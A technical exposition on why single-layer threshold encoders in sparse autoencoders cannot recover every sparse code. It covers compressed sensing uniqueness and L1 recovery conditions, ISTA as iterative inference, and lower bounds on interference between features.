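# Theoretical limits on recovering sparse codes with a single-layer threshold encoder

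## Sparse codes and the encoder that tries to recover them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger network to break them into interpretable parts. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into a longer vector that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that longer vector. The usual encoder only multiplies by one matrix, adds a constant to each output, and applies a threshold. Results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, show that a less restricted algorithm can often find the mostly-zero vector exactly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the one-step encoder cannot do this for every such vector, even where compressed sensing theory shows that recovery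 is possible. How serious this shortfall is depends a good deal on how recovery is defined.

### Activations as sums of directions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces an activation vector y, a list of M numbers that defines a point in M-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network is assumed to represent as a direction in this space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, model a feature as a function that assigns a number to every possible text, indicating, for instance, whether the text is a question or is about dogs. Such a function exists whether or not any particular network represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found the word "feature" hard to define and considered several working definitions without committing to one.

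Suppose there are N features, and feature i has the unit-length direction dᵢ. If it is present with strength sᵢ, it contributes sᵢdᵢ to the activation, and the contributions add up:

y = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s_N d_N = Ds

The dictionary is the M-by-N matrix D whose columns are the feature directions, and the code is the vector s of N strengths. Most features are absent from any one input (most sentences are not about dogs, for example), so the theory assumes s is a sparse code, with at most K non-zero entries. The features with non-zero entries are called active, and the set of active features is the support of the code.

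In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate the addition with a vision network. They passed an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball through the network, added the two activation vectors, and got approximately the vector that the network produces for an image of both. Photographs of a dog and a cat behaved the same way. Across ten further examples, the agreement was statistically significant for the activations and absent for the raw pixels. That is a small sample, and Klindt and colleagues also name properties that may fit the linear picture only roughly, such as an object's pose, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. The limits on the encoder do not depend on how well real networks obey the equation, because they already apply in the ideal case, where y is exactly Ds and there is no noise.

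The equation allows N to be larger than M. An M-dimensional space has room for only M mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the storage of more features than dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 directions on a layer of the language model GPT-2 Small whose activations have 768 entries, which is 22 directions per dimension. Because the directions overlap, one active feature also looks like a slight activation of others. Elhage and colleagues showed in small trained networks that superposition is useful when features are sparse, because they are then rarely active together, and when a nonlinear step can filter out some of the noise. Superposition is never useful in a purely linear network.

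Superposition also means that y alone does not determine s, because y = Ds has more unknowns than equations and therefore infinitely many solutions. Under certain conditions on D, M and K, however, only one solution has at most K active features.

### One linear map and one threshold

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder first computes one number per feature,

p = Ey + b

where E is an N-by-M encoder matrix and b is a vector of N biases. The entry pᵢ is the pre-activation of feature i. A threshold function then sets many of these numbers to zero, and what is left is the estimated code ŝ. The decoder is linear: it rebuilds the activation as ŷ = Dŝ, using its learned dictionary, sometimes with a bias of its own. Since the encoder has one linear map and one thresholding step, it is a single-layer threshold encoder. Three threshold functions are in common use:

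- ReLU(p)ᵢ = max(0, pᵢ)
- JumpReLU(p)ᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise, with a threshold θᵢ ≥ 0
- TopK(p)ᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ is among the k largest entries of p, and 0 otherwise

With ReLU, the only way to raise the threshold for activating a feature is a negative bias, which also reduces the feature's strength whenever it is active. JumpReLU avoids this reduction because it passes any pre-activation above θᵢ through unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations, so its threshold varies from input to input, and a feature can drop out because others are stronger.

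Training adjusts E, b and D together so that ŷ comes close to y while ŝ stays sparse. For ReLU encoders the usual loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖ŝ‖₁, where ‖ŝ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths and λ sets the weight of sparsity. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists ReLU with this L1 penalty and TopK, which sets sparsity directly through k, as the popular choices. Some designs learn E freely, while others tie it to the dictionary by setting E = Dᵀ, so that the pre-activation of feature i is the inner product of y with dᵢ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses this tied form to keep each feature a single direction in activation space, even though this may worsen reconstruction.

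Putting y = Ds into the encoder shows what it has to work with:

p = EDs + b = Cs + b, with C = ED

C is the readout matrix. Its entry Cᵢⱼ gives the amount by which one unit of feature j moves the pre-activation of feature i. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) writes its TopK encoder in just this form and trains E and D on codes that the experimenters know. For a single feature,

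pᵢ = Cᵢᵢsᵢ + (the sum of Cᵢⱼsⱼ over the other active features j) + bᵢ

The first term is the signal. The sum in brackets is interference, the part of the pre-activation that comes from other active features. Ideally, C would be the N-by-N identity matrix, which has rank N. But C maps its input through only M dimensions, so its rank is at most M. The impossibility proof relies on this limit.

### A shared encoder against a fresh search

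Sparse coding, the older technique from which sparse autoencoders descend, has no encoder. Given a dictionary, it takes each activation separately and searches for the code that minimizes

Q(s) = ‖y − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁

This is per-input inference. At each step, the algorithm compares Ds with y, corrects the strengths and shrinks them a little towards zero. O'Neill and colleagues ran 100 such steps for each batch of activations in their GPT-2 experiment. An encoder replaces all of these steps with one pass through a fixed function f. Most of the computation needed to find codes then happens during training, which is done once and serves every later input. In statistics, spreading computation across inputs in this way is called amortization.

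The amortization gap is the loss from using one shared encoder instead of per-input inference. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, express it, for a single activation, as

gap(y) = Q(f(y)) − min Q(s), with the minimum over all codes s

and average it over a dataset. The gap is never negative. It vanishes only if some setting of the encoder's weights yields an optimal code for every activation and training finds that setting, so a measured gap can reflect poor training as well as a weak architecture. Theory about what the encoder can express bears on the architecture alone.

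A small gap also doesn't guarantee an exactly correct code. The penalty λ‖s‖₁ pulls strengths down, so even a perfect search slightly understates them. When a single feature is active at strength 1, the minimizer of Q has strength 1 − λ/2, and an encoder that returned the true value of 1 would have a small positive gap. Experiments with synthetic data avoid this problem by comparing ŝ with the known s. On such data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that per-input inference recovers codes almost perfectly in conditions where trained sparse autoencoders level off far below that accuracy.

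The search evaluates features jointly, which one pass cannot do. Once feature 1 accounts for some part of y, only the remainder counts as evidence for feature 2. Statisticians call this explaining away. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder computes each output from that feature's own pre-activation, without adjusting for what the other features have already explained. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes this restriction in probabilistic terms: the evidence for overlapping features is mixed, and an encoder that compresses the input to one fixed projection cannot in general capture the full dependence.

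### Three meanings of recovery

Exact recovery requires ŝ = s, including every strength. Compressed sensing makes this possible for per-input methods, but O'Neill and colleagues proved that a single-layer threshold encoder cannot achieve it for all sparse codes.

Recovery within a tolerance ε asks that no strength be off by ε or more:

|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| < ε for every feature i

Interference grows with the strengths that cause it, so a fixed tolerance makes sense only if the strengths have fixed bounds. Garg and colleagues assume that the strengths lie between −1 and 1.

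Recovering the support means identifying only which features are active. This may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model is representing, say, deception at all. Garg and colleagues study support recovery for binary features, whose strength is 0 or 1, and require the pre-activation of feature i to exceed a fixed threshold tᵢ exactly when the feature is present.

Exact recovery implies both recovery within a tolerance ε and recovery of the support, but neither of these implies the other. An estimate within ε can miss an active feature weaker than ε or report a faint one that is not there. If every active feature is stronger than 2ε, the estimate does give the support, since a cut-off at ε then separates active features from inactive ones. An encoder can also identify the right features but get all their strengths wrong. If the directions of those features are linearly independent,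 ordinary least squares on the corresponding columns of D then recovers the strengths exactly in the noiseless case.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a trained model. It compares an encoder that outputs raw pre-activations with matching pursuit, a greedy method that chooses features for each input and then refits their strengths by least squares. In one configuration, the two methods' supports overlapped by roughly 82%. The refit lowered the relative error by 0.024, and inference took 2.6 times as much computation. A refit cannot recover an active feature that the encoder never selected, which is why much of the theory concerns the support.

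A guarantee that covers every sparse code is much stronger than one that covers most codes drawn at random. O'Neill and colleagues use this difference to explain why their proof does not contradict earlier, more favourable results on shallow autoencoders.

### Three directions in the plane

The smallest interesting case has N = 3 features in M = 2 dimensions. Here the features are unit vectors 120 degrees apart in the plane, with non-negative strengths and at most two active at once. O'Neill and colleagues use the same N and M to illustrate their theorem, and Elhage and colleagues identify the equilateral triangle as the best layout for three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. Each activation y comes from exactly one permitted code, so y contains all the information needed to recover that code.

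Let the encoder be E = Dᵀ with no bias, followed by ReLU. The readout matrix is then C = DᵀD, with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, because the inner product of two unit vectors at 120 degrees is −1/2. Each active feature therefore lowers the pre-activations of the other two by half its strength.

| Code s | Pre-activations, E = Dᵀ | Output, E = Dᵀ | Output, E = 2Dᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
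| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (1.6, 0, 0) |

The encoder recovers the code (1, 0, 0) exactly. The interference affects only inactive features and is negative, so ReLU removes it. Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as free when a single feature is active. With (1, 1, 0), the interference also affects active features. Each active feature reduces the other's output by half a unit, so the encoder returns the right support but half the right strengths. A least-squares refit on features 1 and 2 would restore (1, 1, 0).

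A refit cannot recover (1, 0.4, 0), because the encoder has already dropped the second feature. That feature has strength 0.4, but interference from the first subtracts 0.5, leaving −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero. The same happens to any feature at most half as strong as the other active feature. JumpReLU also drops these features, since its threshold is at least zero. TopK with k = 2 would keep the −0.1 and so identify the right pair, though with a meaningless strength. On (1, 0, 0), it would have to keep an inactive feature at −0.5.

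The encoder loses a feature altogether on the third code, yet its error there is lower than on (1, 1, 0) by the usual measures. The largest error in any strength is 0.4, against 0.5 for (1, 1, 0), and the squared reconstruction error is 0.12, against 0.25.

No fixed gain recovers both a lone feature, which needs a gain of 1, and an equal pair, which needs a gain of 2. In the second case, both strengths come out at half their true size. Doubling the encoder's gain, by setting E = 2Dᵀ, recovers (1, 1, 0) exactly, but (1, 0, 0), which was right before, then comes out as (2, 0, 0). For (1, 0.4, 0), no positive gain recovers the second feature, because scaling −0.1 never makes it positive.

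## What compressed sensing guarantees

The encoder in the three-direction example drops the second feature of (1, 0.4, 0), yet the activation it receives determines that feature's strength exactly. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three strengths leaves y unchanged. The codes that produce this activation are therefore

(1 + t, 0.4 + t, t), for every real number t.

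A negative t makes the third strength negative, and a positive t makes all three features active. Only t = 0 gives a non-negative code with at most two active features. Compressed sensing theory covers two questions that this small case raises: when only one sparse code fits an activation, and when an algorithm can find that code without trying every possible support.

### When only one sparse code fits

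When N is larger than M, the null space of D (the vectors v with Dv = 0) has dimension at least N − M. Adding any of these vectors to a code s leaves the activation unchanged, because D(s + v) = Ds, so choosing one solution requires a further criterion. The usual choice in linear algebra is the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that this solution is always unique and that one fixed matrix, Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹, computes it from y. However, it is rarely sparse. For the activation above, it is (0.53, −0.07, −0.47), with all three features active.

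The solution with the fewest active features is a better candidate for the true code, but it may not be unique. Suppose two codes s and s′ each have at most K active features and produce the same activation. Then D(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ has at most 2K non-zero entries. If every set of 2K columns of D is linearly independent, s − s′ must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

The converse also holds when strengths can have either sign. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, take at most 2K columns whose weighted sum is zero and move terms across the equation so that each side has at most K. The two sides then give different codes for the same activation, each with at most K active features. Since an M-dimensional space can contain at most M linearly independent vectors, unique signed codes require M to be at least 2K.

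The spark of D is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. Donoho and Elad (2003) introduced the term in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. Uniqueness requires a spark above 2K. If the entries of D are independent and Gaussian, the spark is M + 1 with probability 1, so M = 2K is enough. For the 768-dimensional GPT-2 layer that O'Neill and colleagues studied, a random dictionary would therefore make every code with up to 384 active features unique, however large N is.

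Structured dictionaries can fall well short of this. Bruckstein and colleagues discuss one that combines M single spikes with M complex sinusoids. With M = 1,024, a train of 32 evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of 32 of the sinusoids, so two different codes with 32 active features produce the same signal, even though 2K is only 64.

The three-direction example has M = 2 and 2K = 4, so it fails the requirement for signed codes. Signed codes are ambiguous there because (0.6, 0, −0.4) and (0, −0.6, −1) both produce the same activation as (1, 0.4, 0). Non-negativity removes the ambiguity. If s and s′ are non-negative and have at most two active features each, their difference has at most two positive and at most two negative entries. Every nonzero vector in the null space is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so its three entries all have the same sign, and no two permitted codes can differ by such a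 vector. The same argument works for M + 1 equally spaced directions in M dimensions with up to M active features, but such a dictionary stores only one more feature than it has dimensions.

### Restricted isometry and coherence

Linear independence is all or nothing. If 2K columns are almost dependent, two very different codes can produce almost the same activation, and a little noise is enough to confuse them. Candes and Tao measure how close a dictionary comes to this with restricted isometry constants. The constant δ_S is the smallest number for which

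(1 − δ_S)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖c‖²

holds for every code c with at most S active features, where ‖c‖² is the sum of the squared strengths. D has the restricted isometry property of order S if δ_S is below 1, and the property is more useful the smaller δ_S is. A small value means that D nearly preserves the length of every sparse code, even though it sends many non-sparse vectors to zero. Applying the left-hand inequality to the difference of two K-sparse codes gives

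‖s − s′‖ ≤ ‖Ds − Ds′‖ / √(1 − δ_2K)

Therefore, if δ_2K is below 1, equal activations imply equal codes, and nearly equal activations imply similar codes. In the three-direction example, δ₂ is 0.5, so a single active feature can be identified whether its coefficient is positive or negative. The constant for all three columns is 1, so the guarantee fails for pairs of active features whose coefficients can have either sign.

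Only the left-hand inequality matters for identifying the code. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) include a version of it when they formalize the hypothesis that language models represent features as directions. They assume that, for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Dc‖ ≥ γ‖c‖ for every c with at most 2K active features. This remains an assumption for a trained network, because checking it directly would require examining every set of 2K columns.

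Coherence is far easier to compute, since it involves only pairs of columns. Write μ for the coherence of D, take any 2K columns, and arrange their inner products in a 2K-by-2K matrix. Each row has a 1 on the diagonal and 2K − 1 other entries, none larger than μ in absolute value. If (2K − 1)μ is below 1, every diagonal entry exceeds the rest of its row combined, which makes the matrix invertible and the columns linearly independent. The sparsest code is therefore unique if

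K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

This guarantee covers far fewer active features than the spark does, because it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest one. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower limit for the coherence of any dictionary, √((N − M)/(M(N − 1))). For M = 768 and N = 16,896, the size of the GPT-2 dictionaries, the limit is 0.035, and a dictionary with that coherence would be guaranteed only up to 14 active features. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.2, which guarantees recovery for up to two active features, while its spark guarantees it for up to 384.

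### Finding the code by L1 minimization

Uniqueness does not provide a method for finding the code. With 16,896 features and only ten of them active, there are about 5 × 10³⁵ possible supports to try. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. L1 minimization replaces the number of active features with the sum of their absolute strengths:

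minimize ‖s‖₁ subject to Ds = y

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Whether the solution is the true code s depends on the null space. Any other solution has the form s + v, where v is a non-zero vector in the null space. Adding v raises the L1 norm by the full absolute value of each entry of v outside the support of s, while each entry on the support can lower the norm by at most its absolute value. The true code therefore has the smallest L1 norm if, for every such v, the absolute values of any K entries sum to less than half the total.

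Coherence limits how concentrated such a vector can be. Since Dv = 0, the inner product of Dv with any direction dᵢ is also zero, which gives

vᵢ = −(the sum of (dᵢ · dⱼ)vⱼ over all j other than i)

It follows that |vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), so no entry contributes more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of ‖v‖₁. Any K entries together contribute less than half if K < ½(1 + 1/μ), the same condition as before. Under this condition, the sparsest code is unique and L1 minimization finds it. Donoho and Elad proved results of this kind for general dictionaries, whereas earlier work dealt with dictionaries made of two orthogonal bases. Bruckstein and colleagues show that orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time and refits all the strengths each time, recovers the code exactly under the same condition.

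The three-direction example has μ = 0.5, so the guarantee covers single features but not pairs. In the null vector (1, 1, 1), one entry makes up a third of the total and two entries make up two thirds. L1 minimization over signed codes fails on (1, 0.4, 0), which has an L1 norm of 1.4, because (0.6, 0, −0.4) gives the same activation with a norm of 1. Restricting the search to non-negative codes fixes this. The remaining candidates are (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t) with t ≥ 0, and their norm is 1.4 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, the true code.

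A guarantee based on restricted isometry can hold for much larger K. Candes and Tao proved that L1 minimization recovers every code with at most K active features if δ_K + δ_2K + δ_3K is below 1. They describe this condition as roughly three times as strict as the one for uniqueness. It is sufficient but not necessary. The example violates it even for codes with one active feature, which L1 minimization still recovers.

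### How many dimensions a random dictionary needs

In compressed sensing, each entry of y is a measurement of the unknown s, and the aim is to use as few measurements as possible. Two papers from 2006 showed how few can be enough. Donoho, in *Compressed Sensing*, proved that for certain classes of images with m pixels, the number of measurements can grow as slowly as m^(1/4) log^(5/2) m. Candes and Tao (2006), in *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, used a linear program to reconstruct sparse signals from a small number of random measurements. For sparse codes and random dictionaries, the standard result is that L1 minimization succeeds with high probability once

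M ≥ c · K log(N/K)

for some constant c. The requirement grows in proportion to K, up to the logarithm, and only slowly with N. Garg and colleagues use this result as their point of comparison for linear readouts, which need M to grow roughly with K². Compared with the bare minimum of 2K dimensions, the logarithmic factor makes an efficient search possible and keeps the result stable against small errors in y.

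A single random draw of D then works for all K-sparse codes. Candes and Tao stress this in their 2004 paper because one of their earlier results guaranteed success only with high probability for each given code, so every fixed dictionary could still have failed on some codes.

The number of dimensions the guarantee requires depends on c. For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses K ln(N/K), with c set to 1, to calculate a requirement of about 920 dimensions. It observes that a typical language model, with 4,096, comfortably exceeds this. If c were 5, the requirement would be about 4,600 and the model would fall short. Sharper asymptotic results for random dictionaries put the threshold for typical codes near 2K ln(N/M), or about 1,300 dimensions here. The paper's conclusion therefore probably holds for random directions and typical codes, but the order of growth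 alone does not establish it.

The formula K ln(N/K) describes how M must grow when N is much larger than K. It guarantees nothing at small sizes. With N = 3 and K = 2, it gives 0.81, less than one dimension. With K = N, it gives zero, although recovering N unrestricted strengths takes N dimensions.

In 2004, Candes and Tao could prove recovery only for codes much sparser than those L1 minimization recovered in their experiments. For a Gaussian dictionary with N = 2M, their proof covers codes with K up to 0.00023N in the limit of large N. Applied directly to N = 1,024, that bound is a quarter of one feature. In their experiments with M = 512 and N = 1,024, L1 minimization recovered the code every time as long as K stayed below about 17% of N, or some 170 features. They call their bounds overly pessimistic, but part of the difference arises because the proof covers every sparse code, while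 the experiments drew supports and strengths at random, 100 times per setting.

These probabilities don't apply directly to a trained network, because its feature directions are not drawn at random. But they show that dictionaries with good recovery properties are common, so it is plausible, though not certain, that training finds one.

### Recovering the code and recovering the dictionary

All of these guarantees assume that the dictionary D is known. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* distinguishes code-level identifiability, where an activation has only one possible code once the dictionary is known, from dictionary identifiability, where the activations determine the dictionary up to the order of its columns. Reordering the columns only relabels the features.

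A dictionary can have the first property without the second, as the three directions in the plane show. Non-negative codes with at most two active features produce every point of the plane, with exactly one permitted code for each point. The same is true if all three directions turn by ten degrees. Someone who knows either dictionary can work out the codes, but the set of possible activations is the same for both, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. If only one feature were ever active at a time, the activations would lie on three rays, and the directions could be read from those rays.

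Peng and colleagues prove that the activations determine the dictionary under stronger assumptions. D must satisfy their lower isometry condition for 2K active features, which the three directions violate when K = 2. The codes must also be rich, meaning that for every set of K features, the codes that use only those features do not fit into a finite number of subspaces with fewer than K dimensions. Richness is a demanding assumption because it covers combinations of features that may never occur together in sensible text. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that meets the isometry condition and describes every activation exactly, with the same N and K, has the same columns and the same codes. A dictionary with fewer features must use at least 2K of them for some input.

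Other results hold under weaker assumptions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives conditions under which some or all of the dictionary's columns can be recovered from noisy data, even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or the assumed N is too large. A sparse autoencoder has to learn both its dictionary and its encoder, so it can fail at either. The limits on the encoder apply even when D is known perfectly.

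### Iterative shrinkage-thresholding

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) is a simple way to carry out per-input inference with a known dictionary. It minimizes the sparse-coding objective Q, which approaches the L1 problem above as the penalty weight λ goes to zero. The algorithm usually starts from s = 0. For non-negative codes, each pass has four steps:

1. Compute the residual r = y − Ds, the part of the activation that the current code does not explain.
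2. Take the inner product of r with every feature direction, which gives Dᵀr.
3. Multiply the result by a step size η and add it to the current code.
4. Subtract ηλ/2 from every entry and set negative entries to zero.

In one line, a pass replaces s with

ReLU(s + ηDᵀ(y − Ds) − ηλ/2)

For signed codes, the last step instead moves each entry towards zero by ηλ/2, stopping if it reaches zero. A common step size is η = 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. *Towards understanding residual and dilated dense neural networks via convolutional sparse coding* uses this step size.

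When s is zero, the current code explains nothing and the residual is y itself. The first pass is then

ReLU(ηDᵀy − ηλ/2)

which is a single-layer threshold encoder with E = ηDᵀ and every bias equal to −ηλ/2. An encoder with these weights amounts to ISTA stopped after one pass.

Later passes do what the encoder cannot. In the three-direction example L is 1.5, so the step size is 2/3. With no penalty (λ = 0), ISTA proceeds as follows on the activation of (1, 0.4, 0):

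| Pass | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.53, −0.07, −0.47) | (0.53, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.11, −0.29) | (0.71, 0.11, 0) |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.21, −0.19) | (0.81, 0.21, 0) |
| Limit | (1, 0.4, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0) |

The first pass misses the second feature, as the encoder with E = Dᵀ did, because the inner product of y with d₂ is −0.1. But it also assigns feature 1 a strength of 0.53, and the second pass subtracts 0.53d₁ from y before recomputing the inner product with d₂. This removes 0.27 of negative interference, so the inner product rises to 0.17. Multiplying by 2/3 gives feature 2 a strength of 0.11 in the code. From then on, the errors in both strengths are equal and shrink by a third with each pass, falling below 0.01 on the eleventh.

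With the same matrices and step size, the procedure also converges to (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) from their activations, although no fixed gain lets a one-pass encoder recover both. The first pass again returns strengths that are too low, and later passes use the residual to add the missing amount.

Without a penalty, the result depends on where ISTA starts. Every code (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t) with t ≥ 0 reproduces y, so Q has the same value for all of them. ISTA reaches the sparse one, t = 0, because it starts from zero and the inner product of the residual with d₃ stays negative. A positive λ makes the sparse solution the only minimiser but changes its strengths. For λ below 0.4, ISTA converges to (1 − λ, 0.4 − λ, 0), which approaches the true code only as λ goes to zero.

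*Stop Probing, Start Coding* claims that restricted isometry ensures that ISTA converges to the unique sparse code, but this needs some qualification. A δ_2K below 1 makes the code unique, but the dictionary has to meet a stricter condition for L1 minimization to find it. Even then, ISTA with a fixed positive λ understates the strengths.

FISTA, a faster variant, adds momentum. It applies the same update to a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the latest change:

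z = s⁽ⁿ⁾ + ((tₙ − 1)/tₙ₊₁)(s⁽ⁿ⁾ − s⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)

Here s⁽ⁿ⁾ is the code after n passes, t₁ = 1, and tₙ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₙ²))/2. The momentum term is zero for the first two passes, so they are identical to ISTA's. After n passes, the general bound on how far Q lies above its minimum is proportional to 1/n for ISTA and 1/n² for FISTA, with nearly the same amount of computation per pass.

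## Interference between features

A single-layer threshold encoder lacks the later passes that ISTA uses to correct for interference, so interference limits how accurately it can estimate feature strengths and how reliably it can distinguish active features from inactive ones. When N exceeds M, no encoder matrix can eliminate interference, and the average interference has a lower bound that depends only on N and M.

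### Signal, interference and bias

Write eᵢ for row i of the encoder matrix E, so that Cᵢⱼ = eᵢ · dⱼ. As before, the pre-activation of feature i is

pᵢ = Cᵢᵢsᵢ + Σ Cᵢⱼsⱼ + bᵢ, where the sum runs over all j other than i.

The gain Cᵢᵢ is the factor by which the encoder multiplies feature i's true strength. Interference is the sum of Cᵢⱼsⱼ over all other features j. The weight Cᵢⱼ is the same for every input, while the strength sⱼ is zero for most inputs. Because at most K features are active at once, interference has at most K − 1 nonzero terms when feature i is active and at most K when it is not. The bias bᵢ shifts the result by the same amount for every input.

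Feature j raises the measurement of feature i if Cᵢⱼ > 0, which Garg and colleagues call positive interference, and lowers it if Cᵢⱼ < 0. If every off-diagonal entry is at most μ in absolute value and every strength is at most 1, the total interference is at most Kμ.

The threshold acts only on the pre-activation, which combines a feature's own signal with interference from other features. With unit gain and no bias, a pre-activation of 0.5 may come from a feature of strength 0.5 without interference, a feature of strength 1 with interference of −0.5, or an inactive feature with interference of 0.5.

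Interference depends on how encoder rows overlap with feature directions, and only indirectly on how those directions overlap with each other. If the N directions are linearly independent, each eᵢ can be perpendicular to every direction except dᵢ, which makes C the identity even when the directions are far from perpendicular. That requires N ≤ M, but Garg and colleagues show that a similar result holds in superposition, where N > M. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors, add a large multiple of one fixed vector to every feature direction, and add a large multiple of another to every encoder row. The feature directions then almost coincide, but C barely changes because the two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors. However, this construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the encoder rows and feature directions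 have lengths close to 1, each row must lie close to its own feature's direction.

An entry Cᵢⱼ need not reflect any relation between properties i and j. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks with different random seeds, each storing 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights linking each feature to itself were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. Interference had more structure in networks trained for longer. Olah et al. describe the note as very preliminary.

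### A floor under the average

Suppose every feature has unit gain, so that Cᵢᵢ = 1 for all i. Then the mean squared off-diagonal entry of C is at least

(N − M) / (M(N − 1))

The proof uses only the trace of C (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is N, and its rank, which is at most M.

1. The singular value decomposition writes C as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, where r ≤ M is the rank, the σ's are positive numbers, and the u's and v's are unit vectors.
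2. The trace of uₖvₖᵀ is the inner product uₖ · vₖ, which is at most 1. Therefore N ≤ σ₁ + … + σᵣ.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)² ≤ r(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). The sum of the squared σ's equals the sum of all squared entries of C, so N² ≤ M × (the sum of all squared entries).
4. The diagonal contributes N to that sum. The off-diagonal entries must contribute the rest, at least N²/M − N = N(N − M)/M.

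Dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, N(N − 1), gives the floor.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the result for any encoder matrix E, so learning E separately from D cannot get below the floor. They call the argument standard. The case E = Dᵀ is the first of the Welch bounds, which *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) derives from the trace and rank of DᵀD. Bruckstein and colleagues give the square root of the floor as the lower limit on coherence.

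In the three-direction example the floor is 1/4, and the example attains it because every off-diagonal entry is −1/2, which squares to 1/4. For large dictionaries the floor depends very little on N: it is about 0.5/M at N = 2M and 0.94/M at N = 16M, and it never exceeds 1/M. Adding features hardly raises the average interference between a pair, but it does increase the number of inactive features that the encoder has to keep at zero.

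The lower bound applies to average interference, but dictionaries exist in which no single pair of directions is much worse than the average. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, build one from finite fields. With M = 4,096, their construction gives up to M², or about 16.8 million, directions whose inner products never exceed 2/√M, about 0.03. In a random dictionary with only 65,536 directions, the largest inner product is about 0.1. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds such highly structured solutions.

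### Why the gain has to be fixed

Halving every entry of E halves both the interference and the signal. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with the three directions in the plane. If the rows of E = Dᵀ are divided by 10, 20 and 20, the largest off-diagonal entry of C falls to 1/20 in magnitude, which seems to violate the floor of 1/2. But the gains Cᵢᵢ also fall, to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, and dividing each row by its gain returns every off-diagonal entry to −1/2. For arbitrary non-zero gains, the floor therefore applies to the ratios Cᵢⱼ/Cᵢᵢ.

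A purely linear readout that minimizes squared error does choose a low gain. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyse an autoencoder whose readout is A = DᵀD, with columns of any length and independent strengths that are symmetric around zero. Without a nonlinearity, its expected error is proportional to

N − tr(2A − A²)

Each non-zero eigenvalue λ of A contributes 2λ − λ², which is at most 1, to the trace. A has at most M such eigenvalues, so the error cannot fall below N − M. Storing M features in perpendicular directions and ignoring the rest achieves this minimum, so superposition cannot reduce the error further in a linear network. An evenly arranged dictionary in superposition also reaches N − M, but only at a gain of M/N. At unit gain, its error is N(N − M)/M, which is larger by a factor of N/M. High gain becomes practical once a threshold can remove interference from inactive features.

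### The best linear readout and leverage

For a particular dictionary, every encoder may have interference above the floor. The encoder row e with the least interference for feature i minimizes the sum of (e · dⱼ)² over all j ≠ i, subject to e · dᵢ = 1.

Let G = DDᵀ, and assume that the feature directions span the activation space, so that G has an inverse. Summed over all features, the squared overlaps come to eᵀGe, and feature i itself accounts for 1 of that. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

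1 = (e · dᵢ)² ≤ (eᵀGe)(dᵢᵀG⁻¹dᵢ)

The second factor is the leverage of feature i, hᵢ = dᵢᵀG⁻¹dᵢ. It follows that eᵀGe is at least 1/hᵢ. Exactly one row attains this value:

eᵢ = G⁻¹dᵢ / hᵢ, with total squared interference 1/hᵢ − 1.

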